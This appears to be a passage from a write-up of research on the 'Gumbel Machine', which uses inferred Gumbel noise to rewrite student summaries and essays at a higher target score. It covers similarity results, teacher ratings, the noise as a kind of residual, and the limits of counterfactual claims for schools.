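Another test used an untrained Llama model with $\beta = 1$. The average similarity was 0.61 with the student's text in the prompt and 0.33 without it, the latter about the same as asking for minimal edits. The inferred noise contains enough information to reproduce every word under the original prompt, but much of that information was evidently useless once the target score changed. Word-for-word alignment is easily lost, and the simplified inference may have made this worse, because the model is less certain of each word when it can't see the original.

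Four teachers compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the Gumbel Machine and one from the minimal-edit prompt. They judged the Gumbel Machine's version more similar in 64 comparisons and the other version in 39, with 97 ties. Usefulness did not differ significantly overall, but the teachers found the Gumbel Machine's version more useful in 47 of the 64 comparisons where they judged it more similar. This suggests that teachers value similarity, although a teacher who liked a rewrite for other reasons might have rated it higher on both questions.

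### What the noise behind a human text means

A student plans an essay, makes mistakes and perhaps goes back to fix some of them. Gumbel noise plays no part in this, so the inferred noise can't be a record of anything that happened.

The noise inferred from a student's essay resembles what statisticians call a residual, the gap between an observation and a model's prediction. The lower the probability the model gave a word, the higher the inferred noise for that word tends to be. The noise therefore includes everything the model failed to predict, including the student's spelling, opinions and misunderstandings. A different model would make different predictions, so the noise inferred from the same essay would also differ.

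Keeping the noise fixed while raising the score also assumes that the two are independent. If the model can't predict the grammatical errors of weak writers, it treats them as noise, and they tend to carry over into the improved version. A model trained on student writing and its scores can predict more of these errors from a low score, so what remains in the noise is more specific to the writer. The experiments partly support this. After fine-tuning on student writing, but before training to match the requested scores, the noise had a stronger effect on the output, and similarity on the summaries rose from 0.56 to 0.80. But validity fell to about zero, so the model was largely copying the students' texts regardless of the target score.

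The researchers accept that their results are counterfactuals under a stand-in model and don't show what the student would have written. This hardly matters for a teaching aid, since an example can be useful even if the student wouldn't have written it. It would matter if a school used the method to claim that a student would have written a better essay with different teaching.
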